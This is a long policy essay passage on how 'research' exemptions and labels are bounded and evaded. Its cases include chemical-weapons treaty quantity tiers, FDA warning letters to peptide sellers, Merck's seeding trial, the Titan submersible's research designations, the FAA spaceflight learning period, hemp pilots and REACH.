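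| Site | Purpose | Production allowed each year | Declared and inspected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "single small-scale facility", one per country | Any of the four | Up to the national ceiling | Yes |
| One additional site for protective work | Protective | Up to 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved sites | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | More than 100 g and up to 10 kg at each | Yes |
| Laboratories | Research, medical or pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g at each | No |

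The government has to approve every site in the first three rows. It must describe each new site to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency, at least 180 days before work starts. Each year the government reports what each site made, used and stored, and what is planned for the following year. OPCW inspectors visit to check these figures against the records and the stock. At the smaller sites they also check that the amounts fit the stated need, so a site that stays below the limit must still pass the purpose test.

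The treaty also restricts equipment. At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. These limits prevent a government from keeping an idle factory there and calling it a research laboratory.

Members may transfer Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and the recipient may not pass them to a third country. Both governments must notify the OPCW 30 days before a transfer. The notice period at first hampered hospitals and laboratories that needed tiny amounts of a listed shellfish toxin for diagnostic tests. In 1999, members changed the treaty to allow notice on the day of the transfer for 5 milligrams or less of the toxin.

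### One laboratory moving up the tiers

Suppose a university laboratory makes 40 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in a year to study treatments for poisoning. Nobody has to report this to the OPCW, although national law may require a licence. The next year the team needs 150 grams. Its government now has to approve the laboratory, declare it six months in advance, report on it every year and admit inspectors. The same duties apply if production grows to 8 kilograms. Making 12 kilograms would exceed the laboratory's limit, so the work would have to move to the country's single small-scale facility.

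Suppose the defence ministry pays the same laboratory to make 40 grams for testing gas masks. The exemption for small amounts does not cover protective work, so the laboratory may not make any unless it is one of the two sites approved for such work. The drafters evidently worried more about military research than about medicine. But a scientist who studies treatments for nerve-agent poisoning may be doing both medical and protective research, and whoever describes the project can affect which rule applies.

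The 100-gram limit applies to each facility, so five university laboratories could each make 90 grams without being declared. The total would still count towards the national ceiling, but inspectors would have no routine way to see it.

### Cases the limits did not prevent

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Inspectors later found traces of nerve agents at a military research site that Syria had not declared for such work. Syria changed its account repeatedly, and UN and OPCW investigators concluded that its forces had used a nerve agent again in 2017. The limits did not stop a government willing to lie, but the declaration helped expose it. Syria had to explain any trace of a nerve agent found where it had reported none, whatever the scientists there said they were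 studying.

In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of the nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons it had declared. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The poison came in a perfume bottle, and a woman who was later exposed to it died. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and Tuovinen, 2025) includes the case in its history of chemical and biological attacks.

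Novichok agents were not on Schedule 1 at the time, so none of the quantity tiers applied to them. The general purpose criterion did apply, and it made the poison illegal in any amount. Members added these agents to the schedule in 2019. Adding them closed this gap but would not have required anyone to declare a small batch, since a state laboratory can describe the work as medical research and stay under 100 grams.

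Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, whether or not the site has been declared. No member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that asks for one may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

### The exception for law enforcement

The chemical treaty also permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". It bans riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use them. Governments disagree about whether police may use anything stronger.

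In October 2002 Chechen gunmen held more than 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped a sedating chemical into the building before storming it, and more than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the chemical's effects. On a broad reading of the exception, this was law enforcement and therefore a permitted purpose. The word "including" supports that reading because it implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control. Critics answer that the type and quantity of a chemical must still suit the purpose, and that one that kills so many of the hostages it is meant to save does not. They also fear that research on sedating weapons for the police would preserve skills and equipment that an army could use.

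In 2021 the treaty's members voted, with Russia among those opposed, that spraying such chemicals into the air is inconsistent with law enforcement. The law-enforcement exception still sets no quantity limits. Members must tell the OPCW which riot-control agents they hold, but not how much of each, so an inspector cannot compare the stock with what a police force would plausibly need.

### India's peaceful explosion

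In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear device made with plutonium from that reactor and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. The claim was somewhat plausible because the American and Soviet governments had both studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and release gas. Canada had warned India before the test that it did not accept such explosions as a peaceful use, and it cut off nuclear cooperation afterward.

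The main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common conditions in 1978. Buyers had to promise not to use the exports for any nuclear explosive. Because any explosion using the exports was a breach, suppliers no longer had to rely on the word "peaceful", and nobody had to decide whether an explosion was for research. Buyers also had to accept international inspections of what they bought. In 1992 the group went further and generally required inspections of all the buyer's nuclear material.

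### What a countable limit adds

A quantity limit lets inspectors prove a violation without proving motive. If they find that a laboratory made 300 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical in one year without declaring it, the government has broken the rules even if the chemists were working on an antidote. Under the biological treaty, an inspector who found a flask of anthrax bacteria would still have to ask what it was for.

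A limit also restricts what a dishonest government can do while appearing to comply. Zilinskas quotes a former Soviet general who put his country's chemical arsenal at thousands of tons. A country that stayed below one tonne could not fight a war on that scale.

Murder takes much less material, and the amount a chemist may reasonably need for a year's work is more than enough, so no threshold can separate research from assassination. Lowering the threshold would subject more medical laboratories to declarations and inspections, and a state that wanted to kill one person could still stay below it. At this scale, protection depends more on who has access to the material and whether anyone checks the records than on the limit.

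Quantity limits work even less well for living organisms, which multiply. According to Davis, Soviet plans relied partly on mass production from stored seed cultures once war approached. A cap on stored pathogens could have allowed those cultures. Inspectors would do better to count fermentation tanks, secure laboratories and staff, although drug companies also have many of these. Such a count would have had a fair chance of exposing an organisation with 52 sites and 50,000 employees, but not a dozen scientists in an ordinary vaccine institute.

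## Labels that contradict the use: unapproved drugs and the Titan submersible

Chemical weapons inspectors can weigh what a laboratory has made, but an official who finds a vial marked "research use only" on a shopping website has less evidence, because any seller can print the label and it may be true for some buyers. In the United States, people have used such labels to avoid the rules that normally apply to drugs, clinical trials and paying passengers. Authorities can examine what the seller advertises, supplies and charges, but they have often done so late. Investigators published a full account of how the Titan submersible's operator classified its customers only after five people had died in the vessel.

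### How drug law infers intended use

Under American law, whether a substance is a drug depends largely on how the seller intends it to be used. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers articles intended to treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The same powder can therefore be a laboratory reagent or an illegal medicine, depending on the seller's intent.

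An FDA regulation, 21 CFR 201.128, defines intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the labelling. Officials can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, conversations, the product's design and the circumstances in which the seller distributes it, so the seller's own description is only one piece of evidence. By the same reasoning, the words "research preview" on an AI product would be weak evidence of its intended use if the company sold it for everyday work. Like the International Court of Justice's comparison of Japan's whaling with its stated aims, the FDA's approach doesn't require proof of a private motive.

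The regulation also protects ordinary medical practice, in which doctors often prescribe approved drugs for unapproved uses. Since 2021, it has made clear that a company's knowledge of such a use does not by itself mean the company intends it.

Another FDA rule, 21 CFR 312.160, exempts genuine laboratory suppliers. A company may ship an unapproved drug for test-tube or laboratory-animal studies without the application that human trials require. The package must carry a label warning that the drug is not for use in humans. The supplier must also take reasonable care to ensure that the buyer regularly does such studies and will use the shipment for them, and must keep records of deliveries. The label is the easiest condition to meet, but a seller who meets only that one does not qualify for the exemption.

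### The letter to Gram Peptides

Several popular weight-loss drugs are peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. The FDA's *Gram Peptides MARCS-CMS 721806* (2026), a warning letter dated 31 March, describes products that officials had found for sale on a California company's website since January. They included retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug; tirzepatide, the active ingredient in the approved medicines Mounjaro and Zepbound; and "Bacteriostatic Water for Injection", which is sterile water with a preservative.

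The company labelled the products "Research Use Only" and added that they were not for people to consume or for doctors or vets to use, but the rest of its website suggested otherwise. On the retatrutide page, the company wrote that the product "influences appetite suppression" and had "demonstrated significant potential for reducing body weight". The tirzepatide page listed benefits including weight management and better cholesterol. Someone reading such a list is more likely to be interested in losing weight than in doing research on cells.

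The company also sold water, which was further evidence of its intent because customers have to dissolve these peptides before injecting them. The FDA concluded from the joint sale that the company intended people to inject the mixture, which made the water a drug too.

The products were drugs because of their intended use. They were "new drugs" because experts did not generally recognise them as safe and effective for the uses the company suggested. No approved application covered them, so the company could not lawfully ship them across state lines. Eli Lilly's approvals for its drugs Mounjaro and Zepbound do not extend to another company's powder. The FDA did not have to show that any customer had injected the products or come to harm.

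Some of this evidence is weaker because a genuine supplier of research chemicals also has to describe what a compound does, and may accurately report that it reduced weight in trials. *Wholesale Peptide MARCS-CMS 729447* (2026), an FDA letter of 17 June to a Florida seller, quotes passages on the hormone gonadorelin that mention "experimental subjects" and laboratory studies of cancer cells. Those passages could appear in a scientific catalogue. The seller's claim that a peptide called Prostamax helped men with enlarged prostates "for better daily living and comfort" would be out of place there, so it is stronger evidence that the product was meant for human use.

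The injection water is harder to explain away, although a laboratory that injects mice might want it. Evidence about the customers would be more direct, but none of the letters describes them. A seller that asked for the name of a laboratory before shipping would have a much better defence than one that sold to anybody.

### Why sellers reappear

Over five months, the FDA sent warning letters covering twelve products in all to Gram Peptides, Wholesale Peptide and Tex Peptides of Dallas. It had sent similar letters to other peptide sellers in December 2024. The FDA gave each of the three companies fifteen working days to reply and warned of possible seizure or an injunction. A warning letter does not itself impose a fine, and the government has to go to court to seize products or obtain an injunction.

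The owners of such businesses may lose little by starting again. The FDA sent all three letters by email. Gram Peptides used a post office box, and the letter to Wholesale Peptide names no person. Someone who closes one website can open another under a new name if they still have a supplier and a way to take payments.

Product names are just as easy to change. Gram Peptides also called its retatrutide "GLP-1-R peptide", while Tex Peptides sold the drug as "GLP-3 RT". Both companies used "GLP-2" in their names for tirzepatide, although GLP-2 is a different hormone. These names could make the products harder for officials or payment companies to find.

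The FDA's *TXP Innovations LLC dba Tex Peptides MARCS-CMS 735067* (24 August 2026) describes much the same combination of disclaimer, health claims and injection water as the agency had found at Gram Peptides. The FDA had reviewed the Tex Peptides website in July, more than three months after the Gram letter. One case is weak evidence about deterrence, but Tex Peptides had evidently not changed its website in response to action against other sellers. A more careful company could remove the health claims and leave customers to exchange advice elsewhere. The FDA could still rely on evidence of how that company distributed its products, but officials would have to investigate buyers rather than read a web page.

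Laboratory tests present a milder version of the problem. A manufacturer may ship a test without FDA clearance if the test is still in the research phase and its label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Some hospital laboratories use such products to diagnose patients anyway, sometimes because no cleared test exists. In 2011 the FDA proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers stop selling these products to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. After the industry objected, the FDA left that advice out of the final guidance in November 2013.

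The final version still allows officials to disregard the label if the manufacturer advertises the test for diagnosis or helps a clinical laboratory validate it for patients. Manufacturers do not have to police hospitals that do both research and diagnosis, but they can also keep selling tests that they know some buyers will use for unapproved diagnosis.

### Trials designed to sell a drug

A company that paid doctors to prescribe its drug would risk prosecution under anti-kickback laws. But it can pay the same doctors to enrol patients in a seeding trial, and the doctors may believe they are contributing to science.

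Merck's ADVANTAGE trial of the painkiller Vioxx began in 1999, around the time the drug went on sale, and compared it with an older drug, naproxen, in about 5,500 patients at 600 sites. In *The ADVANTAGE Seeding Trial*, Hill, Ross and colleagues (2008) examined company documents that had emerged in lawsuits. They found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that Merck had hidden the marketing purpose from patients, participating doctors and ethics boards. Merck disputed this account, and some of the researchers had worked as paid consultants for people suing the company, but the evidence came mainly from Merck's own documents.

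*Study of Neurontin* (Krumholz, Egilman and Ross, 2011) used court documents to examine STEPS, a trial of the epilepsy drug gabapentin that its manufacturer, Parke-Davis, ran in the late 1990s. Parke-Davis signed up 772 doctors, who enrolled about 2,750 patients, an average of fewer than four each. The trial had no comparison group, and everyone knew which drug the patients were taking, so it could show little about whether gabapentin worked better than another treatment. In its marketing plans, Parke-Davis treated the trial itself, rather than its results, as a way to promote the drug.

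An ethics board could have spotted problems in the design of STEPS. ADVANTAGE would have been harder to catch, because it assigned patients to treatments at random and addressed a reasonable medical question. The board would have needed to know who designed the trial and why it required 600 sites. Signed answers would not stop a dishonest sponsor but would make the deception easier to punish. The deception also mattered to patients, who had agreed to take a new drug for the sake of research. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

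### Studies that patients pay to join

US rules are meant to keep trials of unapproved drugs from becoming a way to sell them. Sponsors and investigators may discuss their findings with other scientists, but they may not promote an experimental drug as safe or effective for the use they are studying. They also may not distribute it commercially or test-market it.

A sponsor that wants to charge trial participants for its own experimental drug needs the FDA's written permission. It must provide evidence that the drug could be a significant advance over existing treatments and show that the trial is essential for approval. It must show that the drug's cost is so extraordinary that the sponsor could not run the trial without charging. Even then, it may recover only the direct costs of supplying the drug, and an independent accountant must approve the calculation.

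Some stem-cell clinics avoided this procedure by arguing that their treatments were not drugs. They took cells from a patient's fat, processed them and injected them back, often for thousands of dollars. Some presented the treatment as a study and listed it on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of trials. *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies* (Turner, 2017) describes how companies used such listings to recruit customers, who might not learn from the listing that they would have to pay.

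In 2015, three women with macular degeneration, a disease of the retina, each paid $5,000 to a Florida clinic. The clinic injected a preparation made from their own fat into both eyes, and all three suffered severe vision loss. At least one had found the clinic through a listing on the register. Treating both eyes at once should have aroused suspicion, because a cautious trial would have treated one eye first and waited. In 2019 a federal judge ruled that the clinic's fat-derived product was an unapproved drug and barred the clinic from providing it.

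ClinicalTrials.gov staff check entries for apparent errors and inconsistencies, but they do not establish that a study is scientifically sound or that its sponsor has complied with the law, so a listing is not an endorsement. The register provides a dated public record of the sponsor's plan, which helps readers notice selective reporting, such as when the sponsor later changes what it measures or never publishes the results. But this does little for a patient who mistakes a listing for official approval.

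### Passengers and scientific personnel

Maritime law draws a similar boundary, but it classifies people as well as products. In the United States, a submersible of less than 100 gross tons that carries even one passenger for hire is a small passenger vessel, and the Coast Guard has to inspect it. Coast Guard policy limits certified passenger submersibles of this kind to 150 feet, roughly the greatest depth emergency scuba divers can reach, and the wreck of the Titanic lies more than 12,000 feet down.

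Owners of oceanographic research vessels face far fewer requirements. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a vessel qualifies only if it is "employed exclusively" in research or instruction about oceans or lakes. The owner sends the local marine inspection officer a description of the vessel and a precise plan for its use. If the officer agrees, the owner of an uninspected vessel receives a letter of designation that lasts two years. The owner must report any change in operations.

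Anyone aboard who is not crew can then count as scientific personnel if they are there only to do research or to teach or study the subject. They may pay for their places, and the 150-foot limit does not apply. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called the designation "essentially an exemption from any USCG oversight".

As written, the exemption has several sensible parts, including a strict purpose test, classification by someone outside the company and an expiry date. But each local officer applied vague guidance separately, and a company could take its vessel to another officer's zone.

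### From "citizen scientists" to "mission specialists"

OceanGate, the American company that later built the Titan, first bought a used submersible called Antipodes. It expressed interest in passenger certification, but the depth limit that came with certification ruled out its business plan. It applied for research designations instead, with mixed results.

| Date | Coast Guard zone | OceanGate's request | Officer's decision |
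|---|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Puget Sound | Research designation | Granted |
| 2011 | San Francisco | Research designation | Granted |
| June 2012 | Miami | Research designation | Refused at first, because OceanGate took payment for pilot training; later granted, but only for college students on accredited oceanography programmes |
| August 2012 | San Francisco | Dives with two investors aboard | Classified as carrying passengers for hire, which the designation did not allow |

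OceanGate's co-founder responded to the last decision by writing that the dives would support two non-profit organisations, including the OceanGate Foundation. The company later sent customers' payments through that foundation. It also called its customers "citizen scientists". In 2012 they were paying between $7,500 and $40,000 each. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, later replaced the label with "mission specialists", a term borrowed from space flight.

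Neither name changed the customers' legal position. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, sets out the legal definition of a passenger in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). Under that definition, a person counts as crew only if they paid nothing for the voyage and are paid for work on board. Someone who pays $40,000 for a dive therefore does not become crew by helping to tighten bolts. The Coast Guard's investigators also concluded that the payments made mission specialists passengers for hire.

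OceanGate became less careful about obtaining designations. It ran its second submersible, Cyclops I, for three years in four Coast Guard zones without a designation letter, before receiving one in 2018. In September 2020, two months after that letter expired, customers paid $45,000 each to join dives in the Hudson Canyon off New York. OceanGate's brochure said the dives involved "scientific research sites", but one participant told investigators that customers could choose to help "or just be an observer and passenger".

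### What the labels did for the Titan

OceanGate never applied for a research designation for the Titan. Only its earlier submersibles had one, though The Maritime Executive's *NTSB* (2025) says a "research" designation let OceanGate avoid the passenger rules. The company also never applied for an inspection of the Titan, and it did not register the submersible with any state or country, although a company lawyer claimed in 2021 that it was registered in the Bahamas.

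OceanGate called the Titan "experimental", which is not a category in the Coast Guard's rules. It again called its customers "mission specialists", though they paid between $125,000 and $250,000 for a trip to the Titanic. Some did useful work on deck, but many did little or no science. Investigators found no significant scientific data released from the 2022 expedition. On the final dive, in June 2023, OceanGate had not fitted the submersible's water-sampling bottle.

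When the company left the Titan uncovered in a Newfoundland parking lot for the winter of 2022, it also hoped to avoid Canadian import duties under an exemption for scientific expeditions. A local university would be the sponsor, and the two signed a cooperation agreement that December.

Rush had reason to know that the Titanic trips were illegal. An employee who served in the Coast Guard Reserve testified to warning Rush in 2017 that the planned dives would carry passengers for hire without the required certificate. According to the employee, Rush replied that he would register the Titan in the Bahamas and operate in international waters. Leaving American waters would not by itself have exempted the Titan from US law, which still applies to an unregistered vessel owned by an American company.

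The investigators blamed the implosion mainly on poor engineering and on OceanGate's continued use of a damaged hull. The Coast Guard listed the weak oversight of research designations as a "critical finding" but not a direct cause. It thought the lack of effective, up-to-date rules had probably contributed to Rush's decision to work outside them. The NTSB listed inadequate passenger rules and voluntary guidance as contributing factors. This division of blame seems fair. The "mission specialist" label did not cause the hull's weakness, but a proper inspection would probably have kept customers off the Titan.

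The definition of a passenger worked well when officials applied it. In 2012, officers in Miami and San Francisco both identified paying customers, but their decisions did not cover other zones where OceanGate operated. Once the company stopped asking for permission, officers had no applications to refuse.

Other companies besides OceanGate looked for an exception. Before 1993, 83 per cent of the submersibles built were research or tourist craft. In December 1993, Congress extended the inspection rules to submersibles carrying even one paying passenger. In the following decades, 68 per cent of new submersibles fell into an "other" category of small craft. A representative of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, told investigators that small manufacturers had all defined their vehicles as something other than tourist submersibles. The timing fits that account, though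 demand from private owners may explain part of the change.

The passenger rules were also too restrictive for deep diving. Industry leaders told the Coast Guard that the 150-foot limit discouraged legitimate businesses and might encourage companies to break the rules. The limit does not excuse OceanGate, which could have sought independent certification of the Titan's design. The world's deepest-diving crewed submersibles are all independently certified or meet US Navy standards.

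### Proposals to end the designation

Coast Guard investigators recommended that the agency stop designating submersibles as research vessels and revoke any existing designations. Research submersibles would then have to meet the inspection rules for passenger vessels, even if everyone aboard was a scientist. The investigators found that the designation rules seemed to have been written with only surface ships in mind.

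The investigators would keep the designation for smaller surface vessels, but require operators to attest in writing each year that they still comply. An operator who moved to another zone would need a new letter from the officer there. The investigators also wanted a single definition of scientific personnel, because federal regulations contain several.

Removing submersibles from the exemption would end arguments about whether their customers are scientists, but it could make legitimate research much harder. If the Coast Guard applied its present passenger policy, a university's submersible might be unable to dive below 150 feet. The investigators also recommended that the Coast Guard work with the industry to revise its guidance on passenger submersibles. It would make sense to finish that revision before revoking scientists' letters.

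Recommendations like these do not change the rules by themselves. The Coast Guard's Commandant responds to major investigations in a separate document, such as the *Commandant’s Final Action Memorandum on the Report of the Investigation* (2024), about deaths on an excursion from a cruise ship. The Titan investigators listed some steps as already complete, but these involved whistleblower complaints, contacts with the industry and a review of the search, and none altered the research designation.

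In October 2025 the NTSB asked the Coast Guard to commission an expert study of submersibles that would consider the distinction between crew and passengers, and whether to inspect every submersible regardless of its category. Canada's Transportation Safety Board (TSB) added six recommendations in June 2026, on oversight, technical standards and safety management. Its chair said the Titan had continued to operate in Canada "without regulatory oversight" (TSB, 2026).

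### Approval before use or checks after sale

The FDA could judge the peptide sellers by their actual advertisements and products because it waited until they were in business. Waiting also puts little burden on honest laboratory suppliers, who need no permission for each sale. But a warning letter cannot help a customer who has already injected a contaminated drug, and a court did not stop the Florida eye clinic until four years after three women lost their sight.

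Prior approval can prevent such harm if companies apply for it and tell the truth. OceanGate did not apply for approval of the Titan. Merck did submit its ADVANTAGE trial to ethics boards, but did not tell them that the trial's purpose was marketing, the fact that would have mattered most to them.

Approval is harder to evade when somebody else must see the certificate before the activity can start. A Canadian company's ships took the Titan out to sea from Newfoundland in 2021, 2022 and 2023, according to the TSB (2026). The Maritime Executive's *Canada Calls for Regulatory Oversight in Final Report on Titan Implosion* reports that Canada's transport regulator knew the submersible was operating. If the ships' operator or a port official had been required to ask for an inspection certificate, they would have discovered that OceanGate had none, without having to judge whether its customers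 were scientists.

Peptide sellers are harder to stop this way because they can post small packages from almost anywhere, but payment companies could refuse sellers who do not verify that their buyers are laboratories. For activities that could kill or permanently injure someone, approval before use seems worth the delay, particularly if it depends on simple facts such as who is paying. For low-risk laboratory supplies, checks after sale are probably enough, but only if the penalty is larger than the cost of setting up a new website.

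## Expiry dates: when temporary exemptions end and when they are extended

An expiry date, or sunset, formally ends an exemption, but OceanGate took paying customers on dives after its research letter had expired. The practical effect of an expiry date depends largely on what happens if nobody acts before it, and on who has to justify renewal.

When an exemption expires, the ordinary rule usually comes back, so the people who benefit from the exemption have to seek its renewal. They are also the most likely to remember the date. With a periodic review, like the one in the American virus policy, whoever wants a change has to do the work.

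### Private spaceflight and the "learning period"

In December 2004 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) power to protect people aboard private spacecraft, but the same law barred it from using most of that power for eight years. This restriction, which became known as the learning period, was meant to let a young industry gain experience before regulators wrote detailed rules. It is broader than a research exemption because it also covers flights for paying tourists. The FAA has separate experimental permits for research flights of reusable suborbital rockets.

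The U.S. Code's *License applications and requirements* sets the terms. To protect people on board, the FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice only if it has caused a serious or fatal injury on a commercial flight, or contributed to an event that carried a high risk of one. The agency can still make rules to protect people on the ground, and it sets standards for crew. Companies must tell customers in writing about the risks and warn them that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe.

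The original restriction would have ended on 23 December 2012. Congress has changed the date eight times.

| Law enacted | Main subject of the law | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2012 | Aviation | 1 October 2015 |
| September 2015 | Short aviation extension | 1 April 2016 |
| November 2015 | Commercial space | 1 October 2023 |
| September 2023 | Stopgap government funding | 1 January 2024 |
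| December 2023 | Short aviation extension | 9 March 2024 |
| March 2024 | Short aviation extension | 11 May 2024 |
| May 2024 | Aviation | 1 January 2025 |
| December 2024 | Annual defence bill | 1 January 2028 |

Only one of these laws was mainly about space. The rest kept the aviation regulator, the government or the armed forces running, so a company that wanted more time needed only a line in a bill that Congress was going to pass anyway. According to SpaceNews, Caryn Schenewerk, a consultant who had worked for SpaceX, said in 2023 that a failure to extend the period might be a side effect of wider disputes in Congress rather than an active decision. Several of the extensions could be described the same way. According to the dates in the Code, the restriction lapsed for five days in May 2024, but this made no practical difference because the FAA had no rules ready.

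Congress had tried to make the decision depend on evidence. The 2015 law required the FAA to report on the industry's progress and to commission an independent assessment before the 2023 deadline. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, did the assessment and recommended letting the period expire. The FAA told Congress in September 2023 that it believed both the industry and the agency were ready for a new safety framework. Congress then extended the period five times in fifteen months. The last extension required no new reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*.

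The companies mainly argue that they are still trying out very different vehicles and fly too rarely for anyone to know which rules would help. By May 2025 the FAA had licensed or permitted 51 commercial flights with people aboard. Axios' *Private human spaceflight regulation is up in the air* (2023) reported that Karina Drees, president of the Commercial Spaceflight Federation, told Congress that regulation could "inadvertently freeze development before industry has had time to mature". Operators also doubt that the FAA has enough staff to write safety rules while keeping up with launch licences. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the FAA's space office regularly had fewer people than it was authorised to employ.

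Those who want the period to end reply that the extra time has not led companies to agree on voluntary safety standards that later regulations could draw on, as it was meant to. RAND did not find that the moratorium had helped them do so, and the FAA suggested that the absence of regulation might be one reason for the shortage of standards. A company has less reason to help write a standard if no rule will require it to meet one. An industry committee set up by the FAA disagreed in April 2025, saying that the pace of work on standards might match the industry's slow growth.

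The safety record does not settle the argument. No tourist or government astronaut had died on a commercial flight by November 2026. A Virgin Galactic test flight in 2014 killed one pilot and injured another, but one accident in the 36 suborbital flights up to spring 2025 is too little to estimate a risk from. The FAA could have written rules in response to that crash but did not, and the accident investigators had not recommended any.

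A bigger difficulty is that nobody has agreed how to tell when the learning is finished. In 2017 the FAA listed signs of readiness, such as how willing insurers are to cover flights and how much safety data companies share. It set no threshold, to give Congress flexibility, and RAND concluded that the list could not be used for a valid assessment. The operators on the FAA's advisory committee wanted to keep the exemption until flights were routine, "which could take decades". Without a threshold, they can ask for each extension on the same grounds as the last.

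The Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*, updated on 17 November 2026, still gives the end date as 1 January 2028. The FAA has lost its formal channels for industry advice, because it closed its advisory committee in 2025 and the committee on passenger safety had finished its work. If Congress does nothing, passengers will get no new protection on 1 January 2028, because expiry only allows the FAA to begin proposing rules. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years from the start of consultation to a final rule.

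### Hemp: from research crop to ordinary crop

Hemp is cannabis with very little THC, the compound that makes marijuana intoxicating. Federal drug law did not distinguish hemp from marijuana, so farmers needed a permit from the Drug Enforcement Administration to grow either. The 2014 farm law let universities and state agriculture departments grow hemp for research, including under pilot programmes "to study the growth, cultivation, or marketing" of the crop. States could license private farmers to take part. The law set no limit on acreage and no end date.

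Including marketing made the exemption much wider, because selling a crop is one way to study its market. Industry estimates cited by the Congressional Research Service already put American sales of hemp products at nearly $700 million a year, and most of the supply came from imports. In August 2016 the Department of Agriculture published a statement of principles, announced on USDA's *Industrial Hemp* page, which accepted sales for marketing research but not for "general commercial activity". The statement was only guidance, and Congress had already barred federal agencies from spending money to stop the sale of hemp grown under the pilots, so officials had little means of enforcing the distinction.

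U.S. farmers grew 9,770 acres of hemp in 2016, 25,713 in 2017 and 78,176 in 2018, according to counts by the advocacy group Vote Hemp cited in Marijuana Moment's *Hemp Farming Quadrupled In The U.S. This Year, New Report Shows* (2019). Vote Hemp's *U.S. Hemp Crop Report* (2019) shows Montana going from 542 acres to 22,000 in a single year. Official totals for 2018 differ widely. State pilot programmes reported more than 90,000 acres, according to the USDA Economic Research Service (2020), but farmers reported only 32,464 planted acres to the department's farm agency. By every count, the crop had been close to zero five years earlier.

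Research grew much more slowly. University studies rose from 32 in 2017 to 40 in 2018, while state licences rose from 1,456 to 3,546, Nutritional Outlook reported from the same survey. Much of the crop was for sale. Processors in Kentucky's pilot programme sold $57.75 million of hemp products in 2018, up from $16.7 million the year before, according to the state's agriculture department.

Forty studies did not need 78,000 acres of hemp. Under the test from the whaling case, most of it was not grown for research in any ordinary sense. Use of the exemption seems to have drifted away from research.

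It is harder to call the hemp pilots abuse, because nobody was deceived. States issued the licences and published the acreage, the 2014 law mentioned marketing, and Congress protected the sales. The pilots also gave states practice in licensing growers and testing crops before legalisation. It seems fairer to call them a planned transition, although that law did not provide for legalisation. If Congress had never legalised hemp, the pilots could have continued as a commercial industry labelled as research, open only to farmers in participating states.

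The 2018 farm law took hemp off the federal list of controlled drugs and created a licensing system for commercial growers. It let the pilot scheme continue until a year after the Department of Agriculture set up that system. The department issued an interim rule on 31 October 2019, and pilot rules continued to apply in the meantime, according to USDA NIFA's *Industrial Hemp*. The pilots were therefore due to end in the autumn of 2020, but Congress extended them twice in funding laws, and they closed on 1 January 2022.

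These extensions were short, and the pilots ended when the second one expired. By then growers could move to a commercial licence, so the closure did not force them to shut their farms. Space companies would face much more uncertainty if the learning period ended, because nobody has written the rules that would replace it.

### One chemical's path through REACH

REACH, the EU chemicals law, exempts research in two tiers, which Pistillo has used to interpret the EU AI Act. The lower tier covers scientific research under controlled conditions, at less than one tonne a year. The upper tier covers product and process oriented research, such as production trials in a pilot plant, and only this tier has an expiry date.

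Suppose a company invents an additive that stops paint from fading. In the first year its chemists make 20 kilograms and test it in the laboratory. This falls in the lower tier, so the company does not have to file a notification or meet a deadline. It would not have had to register so small an amount even for commercial use. The lower tier matters more for hazardous chemicals, because it also lifts REACH's bans and permit requirements, so a laboratory can study a substance that a factory may not use.

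In the third year the company wants to make 15 tonnes of the additive in a pilot plant and have four paint makers test it. It notifies the EU chemicals agency, ECHA, names the four customers and waits two weeks. ECHA can require that only the customers' staff handle the additive, under reasonably controlled conditions, and that none of it reaches the public, even as an ingredient in paint. If a fifth paint maker wants some, the company has to add it to the list first.

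A year later, two of the customers have finished their trials and want regular deliveries. The exemption's five years are not over, but it covers only the amount needed for research, and these sales are no longer research. The company must register the additive before it makes a tonne or more a year for ordinary sale, and at ten tonnes a year it must also assess the chemical's safety. The expiry date limits how long a company can avoid these duties by calling such deliveries trials.

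If the company is still running trials when the five years end, it has to register, stop, or ask ECHA for more time. ECHA can grant up to five more years if the company shows that its research programme justifies them. The limit is ten more years for substances used only to develop medicines and for those that never go on the market. Registration can require new toxicity tests, so a sensible company starts preparing well before the deadline.

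ECHA has to rely heavily on the company's own account of its programme, and a company could probably make a stalled project look active. But the company has to make its case for one named substance, to an official who can compare that case with the original notification. If the company misses the deadline, the registration duty returns, under rules that already exist.

### Copyright exemptions that last three years

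Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, including software. Someone looking for security flaws in a car or an insulin pump may have to break such a lock, even if they never copy the program for anyone else. Congress included a permanent exception for security testing, but it requires permission from the computer's owner or operator, and researchers thought it too narrow and uncertain to rely on.

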